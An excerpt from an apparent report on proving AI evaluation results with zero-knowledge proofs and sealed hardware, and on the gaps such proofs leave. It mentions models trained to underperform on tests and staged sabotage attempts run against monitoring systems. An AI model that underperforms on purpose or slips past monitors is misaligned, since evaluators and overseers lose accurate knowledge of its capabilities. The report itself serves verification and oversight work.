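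Song combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs to limit computation while preserving secrecy. At the default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the calculation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation requires about 6.6 times as many samples. The method took 450 seconds to prove one answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from ready for use on frontier models.

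### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof or hardware certificate establishes that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, so a developer can't invent a score or swap in a different model for the test. Most of the ways described earlier to skew a result would still work, because they don't involve a false calculation. A developer could still prove the results of only its most favourable batch of runs, put little effort into elicitation, or choose a test that doesn't measure the danger.

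A developer may also have trained its model to underperform on tests. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say that making tests reliable despite this possibility is a very difficult open problem. They propose adding a tamper-proof processor to AI chips that could verify how developers train and test their models. The processor might be able to confirm that the developer did not train the model to underperform, but this is hard to do without revealing how the developer did train it.

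A certificate applies only to the model whose fingerprint it names, so the developer may be using a different model from the one tested. The certificate also stays valid if the developer later changes the tools or filters around the model. To close these gaps, the developer would have to prove which model it is running each day, including inside the company, and publish which tools and safeguards surround that model.

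Tests of agents have a further weakness. In a hacking exercise, a proof can show that the model wrote its commands after receiving the other computers' replies, but not that those replies came from a properly working test network. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' answers from FlashProve-Next's guarantees. An assessor could put the whole test network inside the sealed hardware, but the 2026 pilot tested only answers to written questions.

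Within these limits, sealed tests could still improve some of the estimates a pool needs most. For example, an assessor could run a secret set of staged sabotage attempts past a developer's monitoring system. Both would learn how many attempts the system missed, but the developer wouldn't learn which attempts to prepare for, and the assessor wouldn't learn how the system works. No such method exists for incident logs, staff interviews or the history of abandoned runs, so someone outside the company still has to read the records and talk to the staff.
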